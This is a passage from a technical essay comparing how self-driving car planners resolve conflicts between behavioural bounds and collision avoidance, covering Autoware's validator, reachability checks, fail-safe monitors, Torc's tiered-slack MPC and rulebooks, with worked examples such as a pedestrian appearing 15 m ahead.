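So if a hazard appears too late, both layers may drop their stop points, and the car then depends on automatic emergency braking. Autoware puts this braking in the control software, outside the planners. It uses raw measurements of nearby surfaces, and the Autoware Foundation requires it to work even if the perception or localization software has failed. It can brake hard but does not steer.

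### The planning validator

The Foundation keeps the validator separate to maintain a minimum level of safety when users replace the planning modules. But by default, the validator reports an error and still sends the invalid trajectory to the controller unchanged. The Foundation's *Planning Validator* page describes the alternatives inconsistently. In its introduction, option 1 stops sending trajectories and option 2 repeats the last valid one. In its parameter table, option 1 repeats the last valid trajectory and option 2 also applies a gentle stop at 1 m/s². From 15 m/s, that stop would take more than 110 m.

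The validator has four checkers, which detect out-of-date trajectories, badly shaped trajectories, collisions at intersections and collisions with vehicles behind. No checker in the published list compares the trajectory with the drivable area or detects a pedestrian ahead on an ordinary stretch of road. Many of the default thresholds on the Foundation's *Trajectory Checker* page are also very loose. A trajectory fails if it requires more than 9.8 m/s² of acceleration or braking, about the limit of tyre grip on a dry road, or if the car is more than 100 m to one side of it.

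A stricter test compares successive trajectories at the points nearest the car and fails if the new one has jumped sideways by more than 0.5 m. It has its own default response, option 2. The test should not block a swerve that begins from the car's current position, because the new trajectory leaves the old one only further ahead.

Users are expected to tune these settings for their own vehicles, and the Foundation states that it does not promise absolute safety. But with the defaults, the validator mainly catches faulty output, such as impossible curves and missing numbers, and does little to enforce the behavioural planner's bounds.

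### Autoware 2.0

The Autoware Foundation released Autoware 2.0 on 2 November 2026. TIER IV (2026), the Tokyo company that pioneered the software, announced the same day that it would lead initiatives around the new version. The Foundation's *Architecture 2.0* page describes a design in which a generator proposes candidate trajectories and a selector checks them and chooses one. Aurora, a developer of self-driving trucks, similarly divides the work between a proposer and a ranker.

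The rule-based planner becomes one of several trajectory generators. Another is the Diffusion Planner, a neural network that turns random noise into a trajectory over a series of steps. Its inputs include the car's state, the map, the route, nearby road users and the traffic lights. The Foundation's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* page argues that a learned planner can learn merging and giving way from human driving, so engineers don't have to write rules for them.

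According to the Foundation's *Detailed architectural interface* page, the selector merges the candidates from all the generators and removes any that fail a safety check. The built-in checks cover the vehicle's physical limits, traffic lights, crosswalks and boundaries that the map marks as uncrossable. The selector then scores the remaining candidates on safety risk, which generator produced them and any measures the user adds, and sends the best one to the controller.

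This removes the fixed boundary between behaviour and motion, since a generator can choose the manoeuvre and the exact path together. Traffic rules no longer have to reach the motion planner as bounds, because the selector can apply them to the finished trajectory. For example, it rejects any candidate that runs a red light. The lane edge may become more flexible. A candidate that crosses an ordinary painted line by 0.4 m to avoid a pedestrian could pass the built-in checks if a generator proposes it and the map does not mark the line as uncrossable. The design also partly answers the developers' old objection to combined planning, because each check is a plugin and users can add their own.

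A selector can only choose among the trajectories it is given, so it needs a fallback if every candidate fails. The planned backup generator produces a trajectory that follows the centre of the lane.

Much of the design was unfinished at the release. Version 2.0.0 runs one generator at a time, which the user picks at launch, and the default is the rule-based planner. The code for the selector and the backup generator exists, but 2.0.0 does not launch either. If the user picks the Diffusion Planner, a module called the trajectory modifier adjusts its candidates (by default there is only one) and passes the first to the planning validator. This chain does not include the rule-based modules for crosswalks and traffic lights. The selector's checks for them are not yet running either, so whether the car stops at a red light depends largely on what the network has learned.

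The adjustments can themselves cause problems. The Foundation's *trajectory optimizer specification*, in a version from before the release, describes a smoothing step that recalculates speed from the spacing of points along the path, overwriting any stop points and speed limits the earlier planner had set.

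## Mitsubishi Electric: issuing only orders that can be carried out

*Reachability-based Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (Ahn, Berntorp and colleagues, 2020) describes a behavioural planner from Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories that orders a manoeuvre only after checking that a safe trajectory for it exists. Boss's behavioural planner detected that a goal was impossible only after issuing it. With the check, the motion planner should never receive bounds that conflict with avoiding a collision, as long as the traffic behaves as the check assumes.

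### Modes and reachable sets

The planner treats a drive as a sequence of modes, each of which is either following a particular lane or stopping at the end of it. Switching from following one lane to following its neighbour is a lane change, and switching from a stop to following a lane is an intersection crossing. The navigation system supplies the sequence, and the behavioural planner decides when to move on to the next mode. It also has a backup sequence, which is to stay in the current lane and stop at its end.

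Each mode has a goal set, which contains the positions, headings and speeds that count as achieving it. For stopping, the car must be at rest just before the stop line. For lane following, it must be near the centre of the lane, at any speed up to the limit.

The planner uses reachable sets to check whether the car can get to a goal set. A forward reachable set contains every state the car can reach from its current state. A backward reachable set contains every state from which the car can reach the goal set.

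Reaching the next goal is not enough if it leaves the car unable to reach the one after. For example, a car that finishes a lane change at 15 m/s, 15 m before a stop line, has reached its new lane but needs 19 m to stop. The planner therefore trims each goal set G(i) to the states from which the rest of the route is still possible:

G*(i) = G(i) ∩ Back(G*(i + 1))

Back(…) is the backward reachable set, calculated backwards from the end of the route. In practice the calculation only has to start from the next stop, because Ahn and colleagues assume that a car waiting at a stop line can always drive on. At 15 m from the line, with braking of 6 m/s², the trimmed set contains only speeds up to √(2 × 6 × 15) ≈ 13.4 m/s.

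### The test for a change of mode

Before ordering the next mode, the planner looks for one rough trajectory that reaches its trimmed goal set within the planning horizon. The trajectory must avoid the space other vehicles may occupy and leave the car in a state it can safely maintain, either stopped before the line or far enough behind the car in front.

The "capture set" contains every combination of gap and relative speed from which the car in front could force a collision, however hard the car behind brakes. If both can brake at 6 m/s², a car travelling at 15 m/s behind one at 10 m/s needs a gap of about 10.4 m plus a minimum separation.

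The behavioural planner tries only extreme manoeuvres, such as full braking or the sharpest possible lane change, because a single feasible trajectory is enough to show that the order is possible. The motion planner later computes a smoother trajectory with a more accurate model of the car. To allow for the difference between the two models, the behavioural planner enlarges the obstacles and shrinks the goal sets. If the models differ a lot, these margins grow and the behavioural planner rejects manoeuvres that the car could carry out.

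If the test fails but the next mode is still within reach, the car stays in its current mode. To keep the next mode within reach, the behavioural planner sends down upper and lower speed limits for each point along the road. If no input can keep it within reach, the planner tests the backup sequence and switches to it once the sequence passes.

### The proof and its assumptions

Ahn and colleagues prove two properties, safety and liveness. Safety means a trajectory avoiding the other vehicles always exists. Liveness means the car eventually reaches each mode of its route or of the backup. Without liveness, a planner could satisfy safety by keeping the car parked.

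The proof works by induction. If a safe trajectory existed at the previous step, the car can follow the rest of it and add one more step at the end, because the trajectory ended in a state that the car can maintain. This shows that a safe trajectory exists, but the motion planner still has to find it, and the paper's planner searches by random sampling.

The paper makes fairly strong assumptions. It assumes that the self-driving car knows the exact positions and speeds of other vehicles, and that the car in front cannot brake harder than the self-driving car can. It also assumes that drivers behind keep their distance, and that drivers alongside don't cut in without warning when that would probably cause a collision. The paper covers only intersections where everyone has to stop, and it does not model pedestrians.

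Ahn and colleagues also write that when predictions are badly wrong, the motion planner "can ultimately avoid collisions", although the car may miss its goal and need an emergency route. This is a remark that the theorem does not cover, but it makes clear that the motion planner has priority. The planner rejects any trajectory that hits a vehicle, even if no remaining trajectory reaches the goal it was given.

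### Ten minutes on a carpet

The team tested the design with three small car-like robots on a figure-of-eight track with two one-way lanes. One robot ran the new planner, and the other two followed simple rules, though an operator could make them change lane or speed. Both of the planner's layers ran every 0.85 s, and its robot's top speed was 0.4 m/s. To stress the planner, the team sent it random requests. For example, it refused a request to stop at a line while another robot was in the way, but accepted a lane change near an intersection because the robot could still stop afterwards.

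In a 600 s run, the motion planner never failed to find a trajectory, despite delays of 0.1 to 0.3 s, noisy sensors, cheap motors and an uneven carpet. In simulation, the behavioural planner's check took at most 7.9 ms.

The run is decent evidence that the two layers work together on imperfect hardware. It is much weaker evidence of safety on a road, since the robot moved at most 34 cm between plans. The experiment also had no comparison run without the check, so nobody knows how many failures the check prevented.

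### Leaving room for the layer below

The same kind of margin can protect against disturbances such as wind. *Safe Hierarchical Model Predictive Control and Planning for Autonomous Systems* (Kögel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) applies it one level further down, between a slow planner and the fast controller that follows its path, both of which use MPC. The controller is guaranteed to keep the vehicle within a known error of the plan, and the planner leaves that much room around obstacles. The region around the plan is called a tube, and the paper calls the agreement between the layers a contract.

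The width of the tube depends on the size of the disturbances and on how fast the controller corrects the errors they cause. Suppose the controller halves any sideways error at each step, while a disturbance can add up to 0.1 m. The largest possible error z then satisfies z = 0.5z + 0.1, so z = 0.2 m. If the lane line is 0.5 m from the side of the car, the planner can use only 0.3 m of that space. The remaining 0.2 m allows the line to stay a hard constraint, because the car will not cross it even with the largest error.

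A single tube for all speeds would have to be wide enough for the fastest driving, so the planner can choose between a slow, precise mode and a fast, less precise one. Every plan must end in a state where the vehicle can safely remain, such as a standstill. The planner can therefore always use the rest of its previous plan, and Kögel and colleagues prove that if the first plan is feasible, all later ones are too.

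The researchers tested this only on a simulated quadcopter, which replanned every 0.5 s and corrected its flight every 0.05 s. With a single mode and a horizon of 15 steps, it found no way around an obstacle. With 30 steps, it found a way, but computing a plan took up to 60 s. With two modes, it flew directly to the goal.

The contract can delay the response to an emergency. The controller ignores obstacles because the planner has already accounted for them. If someone steps into the road just after the planner has finished, the car won't respond until the next plan. With the quadcopter's timing, a car at 15 m/s would travel up to 7.5 m before then.

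### A fallback behind every trajectory

Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, put the check after the motion planner instead. Their safety monitor accepts trajectories from any planner, including a neural network, and works as follows:

1. It computes all the space that other road users could occupy while obeying the traffic rules.
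2. It finds the last point on the proposed trajectory from which the car can still brake or swerve to safety.
3. From that point it plans a fail-safe trajectory, which has to end in a state that stays safe indefinitely, such as a standstill in a permitted place.
4. If all this succeeds, the car may follow the proposed trajectory up to that point, with the fail-safe trajectory ready to take over.

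If the monitor cannot verify a new trajectory, the car continues with the last verified one, including its fail-safe ending. Since the car also starts at rest, it always has a safe plan. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, which describes the same kind of safety layer, calls the resulting property "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as other road users follow the rules.

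Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series. In one, they connected a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. The planner drove the car at a foam dummy vehicle, and the monitor stopped the car just short of it. In another, a foam pedestrian stood at the edge of the lane while the software simulated someone walking out at 1.5 m/s, timed to force a swerve. The car, travelling at 12.2 m/s, moved into the next lane with a sideways acceleration of up to 4.8 m/s² and then stopped.

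The fail-safe trajectory can therefore leave the lane that the behavioural planner chose, but only after the monitor has verified that the space next to it is clear. Verification took 13 to 26 ms in the three scenarios described in detail, which is fast enough for emergencies. The experiments show that a real car can follow these trajectories, although the hazards were staged and some existed only in software.

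### A learned check

*Goal-conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Sample-efficient and Safe Autonomous Driving at Intersections* (Huang, 2025) replaces the proof with a prediction. Both layers learn by trial and error in a simulator. Once a second, the upper layer picks one of 12 subgoals, points up to 20 m away on the car's possible routes. The lower layer drives towards it using six basic actions, such as slowing down or turning left.

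Before each choice, a neural network predicts how the car and the five nearest vehicles would move over the next second if the car headed for each subgoal. If the predicted paths collide, the software masks that subgoal by adding −10⁸ to its score. The upper layer then picks a subgoal with probabilities

π = softmax(l + m)

where l is the list of scores, m is the list of masks (zero for a subgoal that looks safe), and softmax turns scores into probabilities. A masked subgoal's probability falls to practically zero.

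Huang tested the system on left turns, right turns and driving straight on, with 50 traffic patterns for each:

| Version | Reached the destination | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 94.7% | 3.3% |
| Prediction ignores the car's subgoal | 91.3% | 4.7% |
| Other vehicles assumed to keep a constant velocity | 88.0% | 8.7% |
| No mask | 81.3% | 11.3% |

The mask reduced the number of collisions from 17 to 5 in 150 runs, but five is still far too many for a real car, and the method cannot rule them out. The network predicts one future for each vehicle rather than a reachable set, which would contain everything the vehicle could do within the assumptions. The prediction also covers only one second, and a car at 15 m/s takes 2.5 s to stop, so a subgoal can pass the check and still make a crash unavoidable. If all 12 subgoals look dangerous, their equal penalties cancel out and the mask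 excludes none of them. Huang describes no fallback for that case.

### The pedestrian at 15 metres

In the earlier example, a pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead of a car keeping its lane at 15 m/s. The car can avoid the pedestrian only by moving 0.9 m sideways, which takes it 0.4 m over the lane line.

In Ahn and colleagues' design, the order to keep the lane was valid when the planner issued it, but the pedestrian then makes it invalid, so the guarantee no longer applies. If the motion planner treats the pedestrian like any other obstacle, it will reject every trajectory that hits them. The car could cross the line, since the motion planner allows some deviation from requirements such as lane position. But with the robots' 0.85 s cycle, the car could travel almost 13 m before the next plan, which would leave about 2 m. A real car would have to replan much more often.

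Pek and Althoff's monitor has a different problem. When braking is not enough, it considers moving fully into the next lane, and computes the sideways acceleration this would take:

a = 2d / (t − δ)²

Here d is the sideways distance, t the time to the collision and δ the steering delay. If t is 1 s, their values of 3.5 m for d and 0.3 s for δ give a required sideways acceleration of 14.3 m/s², well above their limit of 8 m/s². Moving 0.9 m would take only 3.7 m/s², but it would leave the car straddling the line, and the monitor does not evaluate that manoeuvre. The car would therefore continue with its last verified trajectory. That trajectory might not even brake immediately, because its fail-safe part starts at the last moment that was safe before the pedestrian stepped out.

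If the rules had allowed the pedestrian to cross there, the monitor would have accounted for that possibility and the car would already have slowed down. If they did not, Pek and Althoff point out, the developer can at least prove that someone else broke the rules. That proof may matter in court, but it does not protect the pedestrian. The car still needs a way to handle cases outside the assumptions, such as separate emergency braking or bounds that the motion layer may break, as in Torc's system.

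### The price of caution

Developers could instead assume that a pedestrian may step out anywhere, which would make the car much slower. To stop in time for someone who might emerge from behind a van 8 m ahead, it could drive at no more than √(2 × 6 × 8) ≈ 9.8 m/s, about a third slower than before. On a street lined with parked vans, it would have to stay this slow the whole way.

In February 2024, a Waymo car in San Francisco hit a cyclist who had been hidden by a truck. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026) cite this among several such collisions in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*. Their planner tracks where hidden road users could be, ruling out places they could not have reached since the car last saw the area. It then makes one plan for nobody appearing and another for somebody appearing, and the car can keep its speed as long as the second plan still avoids a collision. This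 recovers some of the lost time, but the guarantee covers only hidden road users who obey the rules, and Nyberg and colleagues demonstrated it in simulation.

Caution may be less of a drawback in ordinary traffic. Pek and Althoff recorded four drives by a human over a 17 km route near Munich and later ran their monitor on the data. In the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks failed, or 1.6%. They judged 47 of these failures justified, 26 of them because the driver was following too closely. The other 54 were false alarms, 33 of them because the monitor had no right-of-way rules and expected other cars to turn across the driver's path. The longest false alarm would have lasted 1.75 s and slowed the car by 30%. These figures are encouraging, but the monitor never controlled the car, so the test could not show how its interventions would have affected the rest of the drive.

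Dense traffic is harder, because the stretch of road another car might occupy grows with the square of time. If a driver may brake or accelerate at up to 5 m/s², after 3 s the car could be anywhere in a 45 m stretch. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, warn that such worst-case assumptions can leave a planner with no feasible plan. Their system instead estimates each driver's range of accelerations from an initial guess and the driver's behaviour so far. If that range is 1.5 m/s² either way, the stretch shrinks to 13.5 m and many more gaps become usable.

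The system widens the range whenever a driver exceeds it, but by then the driver has already done something the current plan did not allow for. The first time a gentle driver brakes hard, the self-driving car may be too close. Yang and colleagues note that developers can include the worst case in the range from the start, but this gives up most of the benefit.

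## Torc: bounds that give way in order of priority

Mitsubishi Electric's researchers tried to issue only orders that the car could carry out. Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company owned by Daimler Truck, has studied a planner designed for limits that conflict, which ranks them by how readily each should give way. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, July 2026) calls the planner W-SQP. It plans speed and steering 3 s ahead and replans at 10 Hz. W-SQP is a research planner that Torc tested only in simulation.

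### Soft limits in four tiers

W-SQP expresses each driving rule as a function g(x, u) of the car's state x (its position, heading and speed) and its controls u (acceleration and steering). The car obeys the rule when g is zero or less. For a speed limit, g is the car's speed minus the limit. To soften the rule, the planner requires only that

g(x, u) ≤ s, with s ≥ 0

where s is a slack variable. If the car drives at 15 m/s where the limit is 13.9 m/s (50 km/h), s has to be at least 1.1.

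W-SQP's objective includes a penalty on the slack:

J_slack = Σ_j ρ_j Σ_k (s_k^(j))²

The sums run over four tiers j and 30 time steps k, each 0.1 s long. The weight ρ_j is much larger for the upper tiers:

| Tier | What it limits | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Distance to other road users, position relative to the road edge | 100,000,000 |
| Regulation | Speed, red lights, distance from the route | 100,000 |
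| Comfort | Braking, jerk, sideways acceleration | 100 |
| Efficiency | Time gap to other road users | 1 |

Only the physical limits are hard constraints. Acceleration must lie between −5 and 3 m/s², the steering angle cannot exceed 0.5 radians (about 29°), and speed cannot exceed 30 m/s.

Collision avoidance is therefore a soft constraint. A hard limit could leave the car with no plan just when it most needs one. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (Fischer, Steiner and colleagues, 2023) also puts slack on its planner's collision constraints to keep the problem feasible.

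To keep the problem small, all the constraints in a tier share one slack variable at each time step, so slack needed for one constraint also loosens the others. For example, W-SQP requires 3 m between the centre of the car and the centre of another road user, using the function 3² − d², where d is the actual distance. If d falls to 2.9 m, the slack has to be 9 − 8.41 = 0.59. The road-edge constraint uses the same slack, so the car may also go 0.59 m past its limit at the road edge without extra penalty. Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge that the shared slack ties together constraints with different units. They also note that their collision model does not fully cover long vehicles. This is a serious gap for trucks, since the front of a 16 m truck is 8 m from its centre.

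### Sharing out 0.4 metres

In the earlier example, the car has to move 0.9 m sideways to avoid the pedestrian, which takes it 0.4 m over the lane line. Suppose that the 0.9 m includes a safety margin, so the car could pass a little closer to the pedestrian. The clearance and lane limits then have to yield 0.4 m in total, so c + l = 0.4, where c is the distance taken from the pedestrian's clearance and l is the distance the car goes over the line. Suppose also that an engineer has chosen a weight of 1,000 for the clearance and 10 for the line.

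With squared penalties, the planner minimises

1000c² + 10l²

At the minimum, taking another millimetre from either limit adds the same penalty, so 2000c = 20l and l = 100c. The planner takes about 0.004 m from the clearance and 0.396 m from the line.

With linear penalties, it minimises

1000c + 10l

The penalty is now 1,000 for each metre of clearance lost and 10 for each metre over the line, however large the violation already is. The planner therefore crosses the line by the full 0.4 m and keeps all of the clearance.

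The results differ because a squared penalty is almost flat near zero. As a violation s grows, the penalty rises at a rate of 2ρs, which is zero when s is zero. The planner therefore always exceeds a limit by a small amount. Four millimetres is harmless, but the result depends on the weights, and with equal weights the car would pass the pedestrian 0.2 m closer.

W-SQP would handle this pedestrian differently, because it has no constraint for painted lane lines. Its nearest equivalent lets the car stray 2 m from its reference route before the slack has to rise, so the tiers would allow a 0.9 m swerve. The swerve could still fail, because after the optimization the software applies hard caps of 2.8 m/s² on sideways acceleration and 2.5 m/s³ on sideways jerk. With those caps, a car driving straight could move only 2.5 × 1³ / 6 ≈ 0.4 m sideways in the second before it reached the pedestrian.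 Braking at 5 m/s² as well would give it about 0.3 s longer, but it would still move at most about 0.85 m, just short of 0.9 m.

### When a penalty works like a hard limit

A linear penalty with a large enough weight is exact, meaning that the planner breaks the limit only when no plan could keep it, as *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints* (2015) explains. In that case the planner still returns a plan, whereas a hard limit would leave it with none.

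The weight is large enough if it exceeds the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, which is how much the rest of the objective would improve for each unit the constraint is loosened. In the example, one metre less clearance would reduce the lane crossing by one metre and its penalty by 10. The multiplier is therefore 10, and any linear weight above 10 preserves the full clearance.

But the multiplier depends on the situation. If there is a truck in the next lane, keeping out of that lane is worth far more than 10 per metre, and the weight on the clearance has to be higher too. According to *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints*, it is difficult to calculate a weight large enough for every situation. Engineers can pick a very large one to be safe, but if it is too large, the optimizer can no longer detect changes in the rest of the objective.

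Torc's researchers knew about this property but chose squared penalties because they are smooth, whereas linear penalties have a kink at zero. They found that the smoothness made their solver markedly more reliable over 28,131 optimizations. They accept that small violations add almost no penalty, and suggest trying linear penalties in future work.

### Weights and strict priority

Neither kind of penalty gives one rule strict priority over another. With linear weights of 1,000 for lost clearance and 10 for lane violation, the planner will give up one unit of clearance to avoid more than 100 units of lane violation.

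This can easily happen, because the planner adds up violations over time. Suppose the car can keep its full clearance only by driving 0.4 m over the line for all 30 steps of the plan. The penalty for that is 30 × 0.4 × 10 = 120. The penalty for passing the pedestrian 0.1 m closer for a single step is 100, so the planner passes closer. Squared penalties give large lane violations even more weight. At any one step, a lane violation slightly more than 10 times the clearance violation outweighs it, because 10² = 100. Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge this and call their weights a "priority bias".

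A planner can enforce strict priority by solving for one level at a time. Engineers call this lexicographic optimization, after the way a dictionary orders words: the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. *Blameless and Optimal Control under Prioritized Safety Constraints* (2023) gives the general form. For each level j in turn, the planner solves

min q_j(w) subject to q_i(w) ≤ q_i* for every i < j

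Here w is the plan, q_j(w) is its violation at level j, and q_i* is the smallest violation found at an earlier level i. In the example, the first optimization finds that the car can keep its full clearance. The second finds that the car must cross the lane line by at least 0.4 m to do so. The planner would not reduce the clearance to shorten the crossing, even if the car had to stay over the line for the whole plan.

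The drawback of solving the tiers in sequence is computing time, since each tier needs its own optimization. W-SQP typically takes 28 ms to solve one problem. If each of the four tiers took that long, a plan would take 112 ms, more than the 100 ms available at 10 Hz. Hajieghrary and colleagues add that solving in sequence would make it harder to save time by starting each optimization from the previous solution.

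Simpler problems can be solved much faster. *Prioritized Constraints in Optimization-Based Control* (Arnström and Garofalo, 2025) presents a solver that resolved six levels of conflicting constraints within 10 ms in a simulated steering task. The top three levels were the mechanical steering limit, tyre grip and staying on the road, and the bottom three were obstacles of differing importance. Changing the order of the obstacles changed the car's path, as it should. The existing solvers used for comparison would have been too slow. But the simulated car drove at a constant speed, its equations were linear, and the planner planned only 0.3 s ahead, which is 4.5 m of road at 15 m/s.

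Another approach is to encode the whole ranking in a single number, so the optimizer has only one number to minimise however many rules there are. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, divide each rule's violation into a limited number of steps and give each rule its own binary digits. In their example, a car comes up behind a broken-down vehicle. A collision adds 32 to a plan's score. The progress rule has three digits and can add at most 28, and the lane rule has two digits and can add at most 3. Together these two lower rules can add at most 31, so a plan with a collision always scores worse than one without. The best plan, which passes the vehicle and returns to its lane, scored 5, while a plan with a collision scored 48.

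The steps also make the order of priority slightly less strict. If two plans fall within the same step on one rule, the next rule down decides between them, so the planner may choose the plan that is slightly worse on the more important rule. Halder and colleagues treat this as an error and show that finer steps reduce it. On the road, it may be an advantage. A strict planner would swing all the way across the next lane to gain one millimetre of clearance, but a planner that measured clearance in steps of, say, 5 cm usually would not.

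*Lexicographic Descent* (Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, 2024) keeps a single weighted sum but shrinks the weights of the less important rules during optimization, so that the sum approaches the strict priority order. The paper reports better results than level-by-level optimization in a driving case study.

### Where the order comes from

W-SQP's ranking builds on rulebooks, which Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed at the self-driving car company nuTonomy and described in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome breaks it. For a speed limit, this could be the time the car spends above it. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid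 a crash will at least slow down.

Rulebooks have "no concept of infeasibility", since there is always a least bad outcome. In one example, a car can either hit an obstacle or cross a double solid line into an empty lane. The rule against collisions ranks higher, so the car crosses the line.

The order can leave some priorities undecided. In an example with a stationary vehicle, getting past it ranks highest and a short path ranks lowest, but neither keeping clear of the vehicle nor staying in the lane ranks above the other. Developers can then choose which of the two comes first. Censi and colleagues tried both orders with the planner of nuTonomy's research car. It planned a path over the lane boundary when clearance came first, but stayed in the lane and passed closer to the vehicle when lane keeping did.

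In another test, the order of priorities determined which vehicle the car hit. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards it. With braking limited to 3.5 m/s², it could not avoid a collision. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When avoiding collisions that were its own fault took priority, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way, so it was less to blame but the impact was faster.

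Censi and colleagues argue that regulators should set the priorities for safety and liability after a public debate. NuTonomy's software used about 15 rules, but they estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups.

### 150 recorded drives

Hajieghrary and colleagues tested W-SQP on 150 scenarios of about 19 s each from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. They favoured complicated scenarios. W-SQP drove one car in a simulator while simulated drivers reacted to it. For comparison, they replayed that car's recorded driving, which they treat as human driving, although software may have been in control.

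Without a time limit, the solver took a median of 28 ms but occasionally much longer, up to 5.74 s. A car at 15 m/s would travel 86 m in that time. The researchers then told the solver to stop after 90 ms and return its best plan so far, which reduced the maximum to 104 ms. The solver reached the limit in 11.9% of cases. An unfinished plan may break the laws of motion, and in one case the predicted position after a single step was 15.5 m from where the controls would have taken the car. The software therefore keeps the controls and recalculates the position. The tests ran on a workstation, and the researchers have not yet tried the solver on a car's computer.

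They scored the drives on 16 safety and traffic rules that do not depend on following the recorded path. The score for each rule is the percentage of time steps on which the car did not break it. On average, W-SQP scored 93.6% and the recorded drivers 93.7%. However, it did significantly worse on four rules:

| Rule | Recorded drivers | W-SQP |
|---|---|---|
| Not crossing the road edge | 99.98% | 97.12% |
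| Obeying the speed limit | 99.50% | 97.25% |
| Staying within 5 m of a mapped lane | 100.00% | 97.94% |
| Keeping out of bike lanes | 99.04% | 98.08% |

The largest drop was on the road edge, which is in W-SQP's top tier. W-SQP relaxed its road-edge limit on 4.9% of time steps and its distance to other road users on 2.5%, but the speed limit, one tier down, on only 1.6%. So a limit with a higher weight is not necessarily relaxed less often. The frequency also depends on how often the limit is hard to meet and, in W-SQP, on which other limits share its slack.

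Hajieghrary and colleagues found the three largest drops mainly in scenarios where W-SQP had strayed furthest from the recorded path. In the half of the scenarios where it stayed closest, the drops disappeared. They describe the failures as brief recoveries in the hardest scenes. This is plausible but not very reassuring, because the hardest scenes are where a planner most needs to relax the right limit.

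W-SQP scored slightly better than the recorded drivers on distance to vehicles and on distance to pedestrians and cyclists, but the differences are small enough to be chance. The distance rules count every step on which the car comes within about 0.6 m of one of them, so the scores are not crash rates. The comparison also slightly favours W-SQP, because a replayed driver cannot react to the simulated traffic.

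The best evidence for the tiers is a test that gave all four the same weight. The average deficit on the 16 rules grew from 0.04 to 0.91 percentage points. When every weight was raised to the level of the top tier, the deficit was 1.03 points, so heavier penalties alone did not make up for the loss of the ranking.

These tests had no behavioural planner. W-SQP took its route from the recorded drive, and 12 of the 25 rules in the full scoring system, including those for stop signs and crosswalks, had no constraint of their own. The results show how a motion planner can share out violations, but not how it would treat a behavioural planner's instruction to stop or stay in lane.

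W-SQP also logs how far it relaxed each rule in every cycle. An investigator could use this record if someone questioned a manoeuvre like the unnecessary lane crossings that led Zoox to recall its software.

### Relaxing one limit at a time

A planner can also keep collision avoidance hard and relax only the limits that its designers have approved. Prignoli, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Priority-Driven Safe Model Predictive Control Approach to Autonomous Driving Applications*, argue that engineers choose penalty weights largely by trial and error, which becomes impractical as the number of slack variables grows. Their planner has a list of relaxation modes instead, and uses the first one that makes the problem feasible:

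1. Relax the following distance.
2. Relax the following distance and the limit on braking.
3. Change lane, and relax the comfort limits on sideways acceleration and jerk.

The designers also cap how far each limit can be relaxed, so the second mode cannot require more braking than the car can produce. To save time, the planner uses two neural networks for each mode. One predicts whether the mode would make the problem feasible, and the other predicts how much relaxation the mode needs.

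The researchers simulated two motorway scenarios based on recorded traffic. In the first, another vehicle cut in front of the car. Relaxing the following distance was not enough at first, so the planner also braked harder than its comfort limit allowed. Once the danger had passed, it returned to the first mode and gradually restored the normal gap. In the second scenario, neither of the first two modes was enough, so the car moved one lane to the left.

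This order is easier to explain to a passenger or a court than a set of weights, because nobody has to work out how many metres over one limit are equivalent to a metre over another. But two simulated scenarios are weak evidence that it works in general. The safety proof assumes that the neural networks' errors stay within a known bound and that other vehicles don't depart too far from their predicted movements. If either assumption fails, the algorithm reports failure and exits, so the car would need a separate fallback. W-SQP would still return a plan, but that plan might pass too close to someone.

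### Bounds that start too tight

Some conflicts arise because the behavioural planner's bounds were stricter than necessary. In *How To Not Drive*, a paper from Huawei, Rezaee and Yadmellat (2021) criticise the usual practice of translating each decision into constraints by a fixed rule. For instance, the behavioural planner may require the same minimum gap whenever it decides to pass a parked car. This works on most roads, but a narrow one may not have room for the gap, and the motion planner then fails even though a careful driver could get through. Engineers tend to choose cautious values that suit as many situations as possible, and then have to add rules for relaxing them.

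Rezaee and Yadmellat instead learn the constraints from human driving. Their motion planner generates 91 candidate trajectories, from 7 sideways positions and 13 speeds. A neural network rejects those it classifies as forbidden, and the planner picks the best of the rest with a simple cost function based on smoothness, speed and lane position. To train the network, they compared the planner's choices with recordings of drivers on a motorway in Los Angeles, and labelled a choice as forbidden whenever it looked unlike human driving.

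With the learned constraints, 0.5% of the plans led to a collision and 0.3% left the road. In another 1.6% of cases, the network rejected all 91 candidates, so the planner had no plan. Learning therefore did not solve the original problem, and Rezaee and Yadmellat call the constraints "rather restrictive". The test was also fairly easy, because it checked single plans instead of a continuous drive.

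A network trained this way would probably be little help with the pedestrian at 15 m. Drivers on a motorway hardly ever swerve around someone on foot, so the swerve would be unlike anything in the recordings, and the network might well rule it out.

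## Uber in Tempe: an emergency response held back

Torc's planner exceeds its comfort limits when it has to. In 2018, the software in Uber's test cars instead held off braking for a second if avoiding a collision would have taken harder braking than its limits allowed. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars, a modified Volvo XC90, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona.

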